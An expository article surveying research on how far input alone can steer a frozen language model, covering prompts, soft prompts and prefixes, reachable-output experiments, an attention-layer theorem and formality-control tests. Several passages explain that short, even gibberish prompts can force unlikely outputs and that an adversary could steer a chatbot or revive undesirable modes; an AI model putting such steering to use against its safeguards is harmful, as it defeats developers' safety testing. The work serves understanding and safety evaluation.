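# How much of a fixed language model's behavior can be reached by its input alone

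## The frozen model and the ways of giving it input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The result depends on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model is frozen when its developer stops adjusting the weights and varies only the input. The same weights can still produce very different behavior, such as translating a contract or playing a rude shopkeeper, depending on the text that comes first. Researchers have studied how much the input alone can change a model's behavior using control theory (the engineering study of how a signal steers a system), the mathematics of what neural networks can compute, and many experiments on real models.

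### From text to a probability for every next token

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). A fixed algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding, cuts text into tokens by starting from single characters and merging pairs into larger pieces. Each token has an embedding, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers, and the table of embeddings is part of the weights.

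The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at each position, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. The vectors inside the model are called its activations.

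At every position, attention multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes that position's query *q* and compares it with the key *kⱼ* of every position up to and including its own. The comparison is a dot product, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

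Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

Input can change what an attention head outputs even though the model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose a head compares two positions and their scores, after division by √d, are 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a token in front, also with a score of 2, changes the weights to 0.47 for the new token and 0.47 and 0.06 for the old ones. The new token's value now makes up almost half of the head's output, and later layers build on that output.

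After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

There are two main ways of picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the input fixes the output completely. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a prompt produces a given output only with some probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Values below 1 favor the likely tokens more strongly, and values above 1 flatten the differences. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) note in *What's the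 Magic Word?* that greedy decoding is the limit of sampling at temperature zero, and they use it to make the model deterministic.

A transformer processes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the model's reply as one sequence, although a chat product appears to keep them apart. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out this lack of separation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input for the next one.

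### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next token in massive amounts of varied text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model treats an instruction as more text to complete. Given "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it may well continue with another exam question.

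The second stage, post-training, turns a base model into one that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. Many pipelines then use reinforcement learning. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. Another version uses a program to check answers, for instance in mathematics or code, and rewards the correct ones.

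Post-training changes a model's weights, so a post-trained model is a different frozen model from its base model. One base model can have several post-trained versions. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters internal representations, uses the open model OLMo 3 7B. Besides the base model, OLMo's developers released a "Think" version for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" version for conversation and an "RL-Zero" version that skips supervised fine-tuning. A prompt that works on one of these four models may fail on the others. A finding about what prompts can do therefore applies to the particular weights tested, and many of the older results concern base models only.

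### Three channels of input

A hard prompt is a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary. The writer chooses only which token goes in each position, and the model's embedding table and layers determine the rest. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ hard prompts of length *n*, or about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens for LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with a 32,000-token vocabulary. The number of prompts is finite and the choices are discrete, so a search has to jump from one token to another.

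A soft prompt is a sequence of *n* learned vectors placed in front of the embedded text. Each vector can be any list of numbers of the right length, even if it matches no real token, and the model's layers process it like an ordinary embedding. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept the model's weights fixed and used backpropagation, the procedure that normally adjusts them, to learn these vectors.

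The strongest of the three is the prefix, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021). It adds *n* positions in front of the text at every attention layer and supplies their keys and values directly, so the real tokens can attend to them as if earlier text had produced them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) specifies that the prefix has no queries, because the model never computes anything at those positions, and that the embedding layer is unchanged. A prefix sets every layer independently, whereas a soft prompt sets only the input to the first layer and the weights determine what happens above it.

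A prefix has considerably more adjustable numbers than a soft prompt of the same length. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of ten positions has 40,960 adjustable numbers. A prefix of ten positions has about 1.3 million by the formula in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which multiplies layers by positions by vector length, or twice that if keys and values are counted separately.

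Each channel includes the one before it as a special case. As Petrov and colleagues show, any hard prompt is also a soft prompt, since one can set the learned vectors equal to the tokens' embeddings. Any soft prompt is also a prefix, since one can set the deeper entries to whatever the model would have computed there. The reverse is not true in either case, because some vectors match no token and some prefixes can't be produced by any soft prompt.

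Experiments on existing models show this extra room. With greedy decoding, one hard token can lead to at most *V* different outputs, because each token determines everything that follows. Petrov and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 distinct completions. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences, without searching exhaustively. Li and Liang compared soft prompts with prefixes by having GPT-2, an older model, describe restaurants from tables of data. They scored the descriptions by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. A full prefix scored 69.7, while the best variant that learned only the embeddings scored 62.2.

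This ordering describes what exists within each channel, which can differ from what a search will find or what will work on new data. On the table task, Li and Liang found that prefixes longer than about ten positions fitted the training data better but performed slightly worse on test data. The weaker channel can also be strong enough for a task. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts matched full weight tuning on their tasks once models had billions of parameters. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) predicts, extrapolating from smaller experiments, that soft prompts should beat optimized hard prompts at frontier scale too, given enough training data.

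Anyone who can type can use a hard prompt, but the other two channels require passing vectors to the model, which in practice means having the weights or the developer's cooperation.

### Steering and weight training

Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it is not input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) define a form of steering in which the operator picks a layer and, while the model runs, adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation at every position. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain that steering modifies existing token representations, while prompting adds new ones.

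A prefix is close to this border. Like steering, it acts on the middle layers, and there may be no typed text that reproduces its effect. It counts as input here because it only adds positions for attention to draw on, and the frozen weights still do all the computing at the positions of the real text. Steering directly changes the results of that computing. Counting only typed text as input would also be reasonable, and it is the right definition for questions about what users of a chat service can do.

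Weight training is further from input control because it alters the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and so changes the response to every later input. A prompt or prefix acts only while it is present and leaves the weights unchanged, so one copy of the weights can serve many users with a different prefix each. Bhargava and colleagues list another kind of control that lies outside the input, post-processing, in which a program re-ranks or edits the text after the model has generated it.

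### Why "the model can produce it" says almost nothing

A model that samples from its full distribution can produce any text, including a working recipe for a poison or a perfect sonnet. The exponential function in the softmax is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and the product of these probabilities is also positive. But that product can be so small that the text will never appear in practice. If each token of a 100-token string had a probability of one in a million, the string would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

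*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a softmax model gives positive probability even to token sequences that could never occur in its training data. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes "than" as a single token, so the two-token sequence "tha" and "n" cannot occur in the training data, however large, but the model still gives it positive probability.

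Some decoding settings can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero, as *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) explains. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the most probable ones up to a chosen total probability. Both discard the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities. The operator picks the cutoff, so whether a token gets zero probability depends on that choice as well as on the weights.

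A small probability can still matter, depending on its size and on how many outputs are drawn. A tester who draws a million samples will almost certainly miss an output with a probability of one in a hundred million, but a service that returns a billion answers a day would return it about ten times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about deployment scale in general terms. Plain sampling is not much help in estimating extremely small probabilities. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ with any feasible number of draws.

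A meaningful question therefore specifies a threshold, a prompt length and a target. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this formally. It defines a task as a finite set of queries with their correct answers. A prompt solves the task if the average loss is at most a number α and the prompt's length stays below a limit that grows only polynomially with the length of the longest answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a single query, a loss of at most 0.69 means that the model gives the right answer at least half the time.

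Limiting the prompt's length saves computation and also makes it harder to get an output by having the model copy it. A prompt of unlimited length could contain the desired answer and a request to repeat it, and success would show little beyond the model's ability to copy. Bhargava and colleagues use greedy decoding and prompts of at most ten tokens, and they ask which outputs at least one such prompt will force. These outputs form what control theorists call the reachable set. Ten tokens are still enough to spell out a one-word answer, so the limit doesn't rule out copying.

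### Four kinds of target

Researchers have aimed prompts at four different sorts of thing:

- An output string: after "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Rome".
- An internal state: at layer 20, the activation over the last token equals one particular vector.
- An input-output function: with the same prompt in front each time, every English word yields its French translation.
- A pattern of conduct: through a long conversation on many subjects, the model flatters the user and conceals its own mistakes.

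Success on one kind of target does not carry over to another. Many strings can each be produced with a separate prompt, but a function needs a single prompt that works for all inputs. An internal state is a stricter target than the text it leads to, because different activations can produce the same text. Conduct, such as flattery, is the hardest to define. No formula identifies flattery, so someone has to judge, and it takes more than one flattering reply to establish a pattern.

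This last kind of target makes the subject important for AI safety. Dorman and colleagues describe how undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models, and how post-training pushes them into the tails of the distribution. If a short input brings such behavior back, it may have selected a latent mode, a coherent pattern that the weights already encoded alongside the well-behaved one, or it may itself have supplied most of what appeared. It remains an open question whether a pretrained model contains both aligned and misaligned modes in this sense, and what evidence from inputs alone could show it.

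## Which outputs a prompt can force

An output string is the easiest target to define exactly, because anyone can compare it with the text a model produced. Bhargava and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) adapted terms for this kind of question from control theory, which engineers use for systems such as aircraft, and the approach is still in use. In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of input as one way to control a model, alongside editing its parameters and intervening on its activations.

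### Reachable outputs and controllability

Bhargava and colleagues define the state of the system as the sequence of all tokens in the text so far. Each time step adds one token to the end of the text. The control input at a step is either a token from the vocabulary, which is then added, or nothing, in which case the model generates the next token itself. The readout is the last *r* tokens of the state, where *r* is the length of the output of interest.

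Controlling a language model differs from controlling an aircraft in two ways. The text grows with each token, while an aircraft's state always consists of the same quantities, such as speed and altitude. Each token comes from either the controller or the model, whereas the pilot's signal and the physics act on an aircraft at the same time.

A target output *y* is reachable from a starting text x₀, which the controller cannot change, if at least one sequence of control tokens (the prompt) makes the model produce *y*. The reachable output set, R(x₀), contains all such targets. For example, if the starting text is "The capital of France is", then "Rome" is in the set if some prompt makes the model continue with "Rome". Each target may have its own prompt, and the prompt may be gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues put the prompt before the starting text, as a developer does with a system prompt,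 but note that it could also come after.

Under these definitions, control tokens go straight into the text, so the controller could write "Rome" as the last token and the readout would return it without the model having computed anything. Every string would then be reachable from every starting text, for every model, and the reachable set would carry no information about the model. Bhargava and colleagues therefore require the model to generate all *r* tokens of the output, directly after the prompt and the starting text. A prompt can still contain the word "Rome" for the model to repeat.

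A model is output controllable if every token sequence is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can test this directly, because there are infinitely many sequences and starting texts. If prompt length is capped, there are also more long outputs than prompts that could produce them. *GenCtrl* (2026) and *Controllable AI* (2026) apply related definitions to conversations, where a user can correct the model turn by turn.

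For experiments, Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version called *k*-ε controllability. It needs a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text and a target, and a maximum prompt length *k*. A model is *k*-ε controllable on that dataset if

P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

where Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs that prompts of at most *k* tokens can reach. A model that misses 3% of the pairs with ten-token prompts is 10-0.03 controllable. The number describes the model and the dataset together, and it can change a lot when the targets change.

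These results assume greedy decoding, under which a prompt either produces the target or does not. They carry over to sampling only in part. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, point out that if no prompt produces a text under greedy decoding, no prompt gives it a probability above 50% under sampling. A text can have a probability above 50% only if each of its tokens does, and greedy decoding always picks such a token. But a token can be the model's top choice with a probability of only 5%, so an output that greedy decoding always produces may be rare under sampling.

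### Forcing a single token

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Prompts could have up to ten tokens, and every target was a single token.

The experiments used three kinds of target. In the main test, the target was the token that actually came next in the article. A harder test used a few starting texts, 25 for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, and targeted each of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. A third test, run only on Falcon-7b, drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so every token had the same chance of selection regardless of its probability under the model.

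| Target token | Model | Pairs tested | Share reached with up to 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
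| Uniformly sampled | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

The figure of 97% or more is the best known of these results and probably the least surprising. The next word of a Wikipedia article is often one the model already expects, so in many cases the prompt had little to change. The results for the 75 most likely tokens cover many pairs but only 25 or 10 starting texts, which makes them less certain than they appear. The hardest test used uniformly sampled targets, and the search failed on more than half of them.

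Among the uniformly sampled targets that the search reached, prompt length had almost no relation to how the model had initially ranked the target token. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely one after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The target's initial probability was also a poor guide to the prompt length needed, except that targets with a high initial probability never required the longest prompts.

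A token's initial likelihood still matters. The success rate drops from 97% for the true next tokens to 46% for the uniformly sampled ones. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a uniform sample of 616 contains, on average, fewer than one of the 75 likeliest. The flat relation between rank and prompt length therefore comes almost entirely from tokens that were initially unlikely. The most natural reading is that tokens near the top are easier to force, and that further down the list, rank hardly affects the length of prompt required.

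Bhargava and colleagues argue that a low probability does not guarantee that an output is unreachable, and their results support this for single tokens. This matters for safety testing because a developer might otherwise assume that users will not see an output to which the model gives a very low probability on ordinary text.

The failure rate also fell roughly exponentially as the maximum prompt length rose, with each additional token removing about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this pattern continues beyond ten tokens.

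The experiment is now old, and its percentages describe three early models and outputs of one token, not current post-trained models.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

A successful search proves that the target is reachable, because anyone with the weights can run the prompt and see the target come out. A failed search may have missed a prompt that works. Falcon-7b has about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts, and for each pair the search tried roughly 26,000 candidates at each of the longer prompt lengths and took about two minutes. The figure of 46.43% is therefore a minimum, and the true share of reachable targets in that sample could be as high as 100%.

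A better search would raise the minimum, but there may be no efficient way to settle every case. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any hard prompt makes a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete. For such problems, checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that always determines whether one exists. Researchers therefore cannot count on a fast, general way to prove that no prompt works after a search fails. The result concerns the worst case over all transformers and tasks, so the targets missed for Falcon-7b may not have been hard to decide.

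One possible cause of true unreachability is easier to check. A token's score is the dot product of the model's final activation with that token's vector in the last matrix. If a token's vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, some other token will always score higher, so no prompt can make that token the top choice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports no such token in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2. The check predates Falcon and Llama, but it makes this a less likely explanation for the targets that the search missed.

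### What a single attention layer rules out

A proof that an output is unreachable has to cover every permitted prompt. Bhargava and colleagues give such a proof for a single self-attention layer. Their target is a set of vectors that the layer should output at the positions of the starting text, rather than a token.

The proof first splits the layer's output at one position into a part from the prompt's value vectors and a part from the starting text's. Adding prompt tokens reduces the attention weights of all the starting text's tokens by the same factor, so the starting text's part shrinks but keeps its direction.

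The output that the layer would produce from the starting text alone has one component along the target vector and one orthogonal to it, meaning at a right angle. To hit the target exactly, the prompt's contribution has to cancel the orthogonal component. If the contribution is too small to do this, the target is unreachable.

How strong the prompt can be depends on the weights and on the size of the input vectors. The theorem states that no prompt of *k* tokens reaches the target if, at any position of the starting text,

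size of the orthogonal component > k·γ

γ = e^α · σᵥ · Mᵤ / g

α = σ_q · σ_k · Mᵤ · Mₓ / √d

Here Mᵤ and Mₓ are the largest norms (lengths) of the prompt's vectors and the starting text's vectors. The three σ values are the largest singular values of the value, query and key matrices, meaning the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. Together these quantities limit how much attention a prompt token can receive (e^α) and how large a value vector it can contribute (σᵥ·Mᵤ). Finally, *g* is the sum of the position's exponentiated attention scores for the tokens of the starting text.

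Suppose, for example, that e^α is 2, σᵥ·Mᵤ is 4 and *g* is 20, so that γ is 0.4, and that the orthogonal component has size 3. A prompt of seven tokens can cancel at most 7 × 0.4 = 2.8, so the theorem rules out every prompt of up to seven tokens. With eight tokens the limit rises to 3.2, and the theorem no longer rules out prompts of that length or longer. Eight tokens may still not be enough, because they would have to receive nearly the maximum attention and contribute nearly the largest possible values, all pointing almost exactly against the component they need to cancel. The rest of the output would also have to match the target.

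A larger *g* makes γ smaller. With a lower threshold, more targets meet the condition for being unreachable, so a starting text whose tokens attend strongly to each other is harder to override. The paper's appendix suggests instead that a lower threshold may make targets easier to reach, but the inequality does not support this.

The theorem requires prompt vectors of bounded norm. Hard prompts meet this requirement at the first layer because their vectors come from a finite embedding table, so no norm can exceed the largest in the table. Soft prompts meet it only if someone limits the norm of their vectors.

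Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound can also be very loose when a matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones, because the formula applies the largest stretch in every direction. The effect can be drastic because α appears in an exponent. If α were 10 in the invented case, with everything else unchanged, γ would be about 4,400 and the theorem would not rule out even a one-token prompt.

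The theorem's biggest limitation is that it covers only one attention layer. A real model has dozens of layers, with residual connections and nonlinear functions between them, and extending the analysis to all of these is an open problem. Even if one layer cannot produce a particular vector, the model may still be able to output the token that vector would have led to, because many different activations lead to the same token. The theorem limits the vectors that one layer can produce, while the experiment gives a lower bound on the tokens that whole models can output, so the two results do not bound the same quantity.

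### Meanings as targets

A user who tries to make a chatbot insulting rarely cares about the exact words. In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning. They published it a few months before Bhargava and colleagues published their work, in response to reports from early 2023 that users had gotten a popular chatbot to give spooky or outrageous replies.

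They define a meaning as an equivalence class of sentences. A function trained on human judgments sorts complete sentences into these classes, so sentences can have the same meaning even if they have no word in common. "Toxic" could be one such class. They analyze only meaningful sentences, roughly those that someone could have assembled from text found on the internet.

Soatto and colleagues distinguish weak and strong reachability. A meaning is weakly reachable if the model expresses it with positive probability. They conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaning in this sense, but this tells us little, because sampling from a softmax gives every sentence a positive probability. A meaning is strongly reachable if some prompt makes the model express it almost surely within a finite number of steps. They call a model controllable if this holds for every meaningful sentence, and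 they argue that well-trained chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings. If so, an adversary could steer a chatbot to any meaning, though they add that the designer could use the same kind of control to keep it away from undesirable regions.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The proven necessary condition is that the function from earlier text to the model's next output is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some earlier text that leads to it. The stricter, sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the context fixed, varying one particular token gives a bijection, so that each choice of the token leads to a different output and every output occurs. A user could then work out, step by step, which token to enter.

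Real models do not satisfy the stricter condition at the level of tokens. Petrov and colleagues' single-token runs of LLaMA-7B produced fewer distinct completions than there were tokens, so some tokens must have led to the same text. Soatto and colleagues postulate a bijection between meanings rather than sentences, so all inputs that lead to a given meaning count as equivalent. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and write that the experiments needed to test it are too large to be feasible today.

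Their experiments concern a different assumption, that a language model can serve as the function that assigns meanings. Models judged which of two replies people had preferred. On a dataset about harmlessness, LLaMA-7B was right 51.6% of the time, slightly below the 51.7% from always giving the same answer. A model trained specifically for such judgments scored 72.0%. GPT-3 scored 60.5% on a subset of the data and 64.5% when its prompt contained 16 examples.

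People also disagreed about the classes. For answers to physics questions, the votes had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, the entropy of a 75–25 split. Soatto and colleagues accept that a class such as "toxic" has a weak basis when annotators disagree. They deduce from the postulate that chatbots are controllable, but the paper gives no direct experimental evidence for this because they did not try to steer a model to a chosen meaning.

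Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction to meaningful sentences. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reachable set becomes unpredictable when its input is gibberish, but a person trying to force an output can enter gibberish. The two approaches complement each other. Bhargava and colleagues cover every possible prompt, but their targets are only exact strings. The targets Soatto and colleagues use are more useful, but their approach leaves out many prompts that an attacker might try.

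### Longer outputs and whole distributions

More recent experiments have forced outputs much longer than one token, though with soft prompts. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) learned a separate input vector for each text they wanted a frozen model to reproduce. From one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. It reproduced equally long passages of fan fiction published after October 2024, so memorized training data cannot explain the result. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. Smaller models generally had lower limits, and Pythia-160M's was 80 tokens of book text.

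These figures come from a lenient test. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. They gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, so an early mistake could not cause later ones, as it can when a model continues from its own output.

Meyer and colleagues counted a success only when the model reproduced the target text exactly under ordinary greedy generation. They tested models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and tried 20 target texts for each combination of target length and prompt length. In their main results, for Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and prompts of one to five vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then fell sharply. The target length at which the success rate was half grew almost exactly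 in proportion to the number of vectors. As in the earlier study, the model could reproduce longer targets when they were passages from books than when they were random strings.

Neither study shows much about what typed text can do. An input vector for a model with 1 billion parameters can consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17 bits, so a single vector can distinguish far more outputs than a single token can. The tasks were also easier than the Wikitext experiment in one respect, because the output followed the learned vectors directly, with no fixed starting text in between for the prompt to overcome.

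Other researchers have tried to control the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just which token is most likely. Bhargava lists this as an open question in *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a summary of the 2023 paper for a wider audience. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) studied it in *Distribution Prompting*, using GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama 3 models. They constructed target distributions with different entropies, from all the probability on one token to an equal share for every token, and optimized prompts to match them.

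Target distributions with very low or very high entropy were the easiest to match. With soft prompts on the smaller Llama model, the error was close to zero when nearly all the probability belonged to one token. In all four models, the error grew as the target became more spread out, peaked at moderate entropy, and fell again toward the uniform distribution. At moderate entropy, targets were easier to match when a few tokens stood out. Hard prompts generally did worse than soft ones.

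Distributions that a language model had produced were easier to match than artificial ones, even when they came from a model with a different tokenizer. Wang and colleagues found the same peak at moderate entropy in models with random weights, so it does not come from what the models learned in training. Part of the difficulty comes from the output layer. In the smaller Llama model, this layer computes the probabilities of 128,256 tokens from a final activation of 2,048 numbers, so no prompt, hard or soft, can produce most conceivable distributions. A prompt that makes one token the top choice can therefore still give little control over how the remaining probability is spread.

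## Reaching a target from any starting conversation

A prompt that makes a model produce a certain output after one starting text may fail after another. Someone building a product on a language model needs a working prompt to exist, and also needs the model to do what the request says, whatever came earlier in the conversation. *GenCtrl*, published in January 2026 by Emily Cheng and colleagues at Apple and two universities, separates these demands and tests them on conversations of up to five turns.

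### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

In this setup, the starting text is the opening of a conversation. At each turn, the user enters an input and the model replies. A function called the readout maps the reply to a value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The target is one of these values, so many different replies can match it. The reachable set of a starting text contains every value that some sequence of inputs produces by a given turn.

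A model is controllable on a set of values if, from every starting text, some input can bring it to each value in the set. The input can differ between starting texts, so no single prompt has to work for all of them.

A model is well calibrated when its output has the value the user requested. Suppose a model wrote at formality 0.9 whenever the user asked for 0.1, and at 0.1 whenever the user asked for 0.9. Both values would be reachable from every starting conversation, and a user who knew about the reversal could get either one by asking for the other, but the model would be badly calibrated.

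Cheng and colleagues relax the first two definitions to make them testable. A reply counts as hitting a score if it comes within a tolerance γ of it, because text is discrete and may never produce a score of exactly one third. They also count a value as controllable if at least a share 1 − α of starting texts reach it, and they set α to 0.1. Otherwise, a single unusual starting text could make a value count as uncontrollable.

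### How many conversations to sample

Nobody can try every input. The tester instead chooses a distribution of inputs, draws from it at random, runs the conversations and records the values that come out. For this purpose the tester divides the scale into *N* bins and picks a threshold *p*, below which a bin's probability counts as negligible. The sample then hits every bin with a probability of at least *p*, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of conversations *m* satisfies

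m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

One conversation misses a given bin of this kind with probability at most 1 − p, so *m* independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With *N* bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the second term. The first term is needed because *m* conversations can hit at most *m* bins.

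For a formality score between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, *N* is 10. If δ and *p* are both 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. The bound requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They approximated the true distribution with 10,000 replies and repeated the estimate 200 times. Samples of 104 met the guaranteed confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

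Controllability requires such an estimate for each of *k* random starting texts. The method keeps only the values that appear in all *k* reachable sets. Its second bound is

k ≥ log(ε·δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the result may wrongly include and δ′ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α at 0.1, ε at 0.05 and δ′ at 0.025, this gives 64 starting texts. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, each reachable set must then be much more reliable than before, which raises *m* to 198 and the total to about 12,700 conversations.

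The second bound covers only values that the method wrongly includes. Cheng and colleagues' claim that the method never wrongly leaves one out does not follow. A value that 95% of starting texts reach counts as controllable at α = 0.1. If the other 5% never come near it, the method keeps it after 64 random starts only about 4% of the time. A result of "not controllable" may therefore be due to just one or two starting texts.

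*Controllable AI*, a 2026 article by Carmen Amo Alonso (also an author of *GenCtrl*) and Marco Pavone, describes a more lenient rule that keeps any value reached from a share 1 − α of the sampled starts. The article reuses the same bound on *k*, but the proof of that bound applies only to the strict rule.

### The formality test

The main experiment used three small post-trained models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings, which were unrelated to formality. The user then asked for a story at a given percentage of formality, drawn uniformly from the whole scale, and a separate neural network scored the reply. If the score was off, an automatic message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. In one version, the first request also contained five example texts with their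 formality levels.

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, although the controllable range grew over the conversation. All three tended toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than the feedback did. Both models covered more of the scale after one turn with examples than after five turns without them. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

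Even though each correction stated the size of the miss, the scores did not settle on the target, and many conversations overshot it. In one conversation, the request was for 96.31% formality and Qwen3-4B's first reply scored 99.72%. After four corrections the score was still above 99.6%, and the fifth reply repeated the second word for word. This counts as a hit because the miss is within the tolerance of ten percentage points. In another, the request was for 25.65%, and a single correction moved Qwen3-4B's score from 12.27% to 25.24%. In both conversations, the model imitated the example closest to the requested level and then changed a few words.

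Controllability and calibration did not always go together. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were equally controllable when given examples, but Qwen3-4B was better calibrated, following the requests more closely with a median error of 0.09. When asked instead for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B was usually right but still not controllable, because its success depended on the starting text.

A model's controllability on one task was also a poor predictor of its controllability on another. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B was controllable on 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B on 18%, and Qwen3-4B, which did best on formality, on only 7%. Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

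Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on formality, without examples. (Their text gives five turns for this comparison, but the figure caption gives one.) The controllable share of the scale rose with model size. Calibration improved most between the smallest models and then leveled off, and the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average.

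A model that picked its formality at random would miss by one third on average, and one that always wrote at formality 0.5 would miss by 0.25. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores correlated with the requested ones, but its average error was no smaller than if it had always written at 0.5. Qwen3-4B's much smaller error with five examples suggests that the wording of the request accounts for a good part of the 14-billion-parameter model's error. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

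### Side effects in larger models

A single formality score cannot show what else changed in the text. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models of up to 70 billion parameters, as well as several GPT models, to rewrite texts. They scored each result on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is then a point in a space with four dimensions, and a request is an arrow from the original to the desired point. They split the error into two parts:

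miscalibration = error along the arrow / length of the requested change

side effects = error at right angles to the arrow / length of the actual change

Suppose a user wants formality raised from 0.4 to 0.8 with everything else unchanged. If the model raises it only to 0.6 and also increases reading difficulty by 0.15, it falls 0.2 short of the requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The length of the actual change is √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25, so side effects are 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

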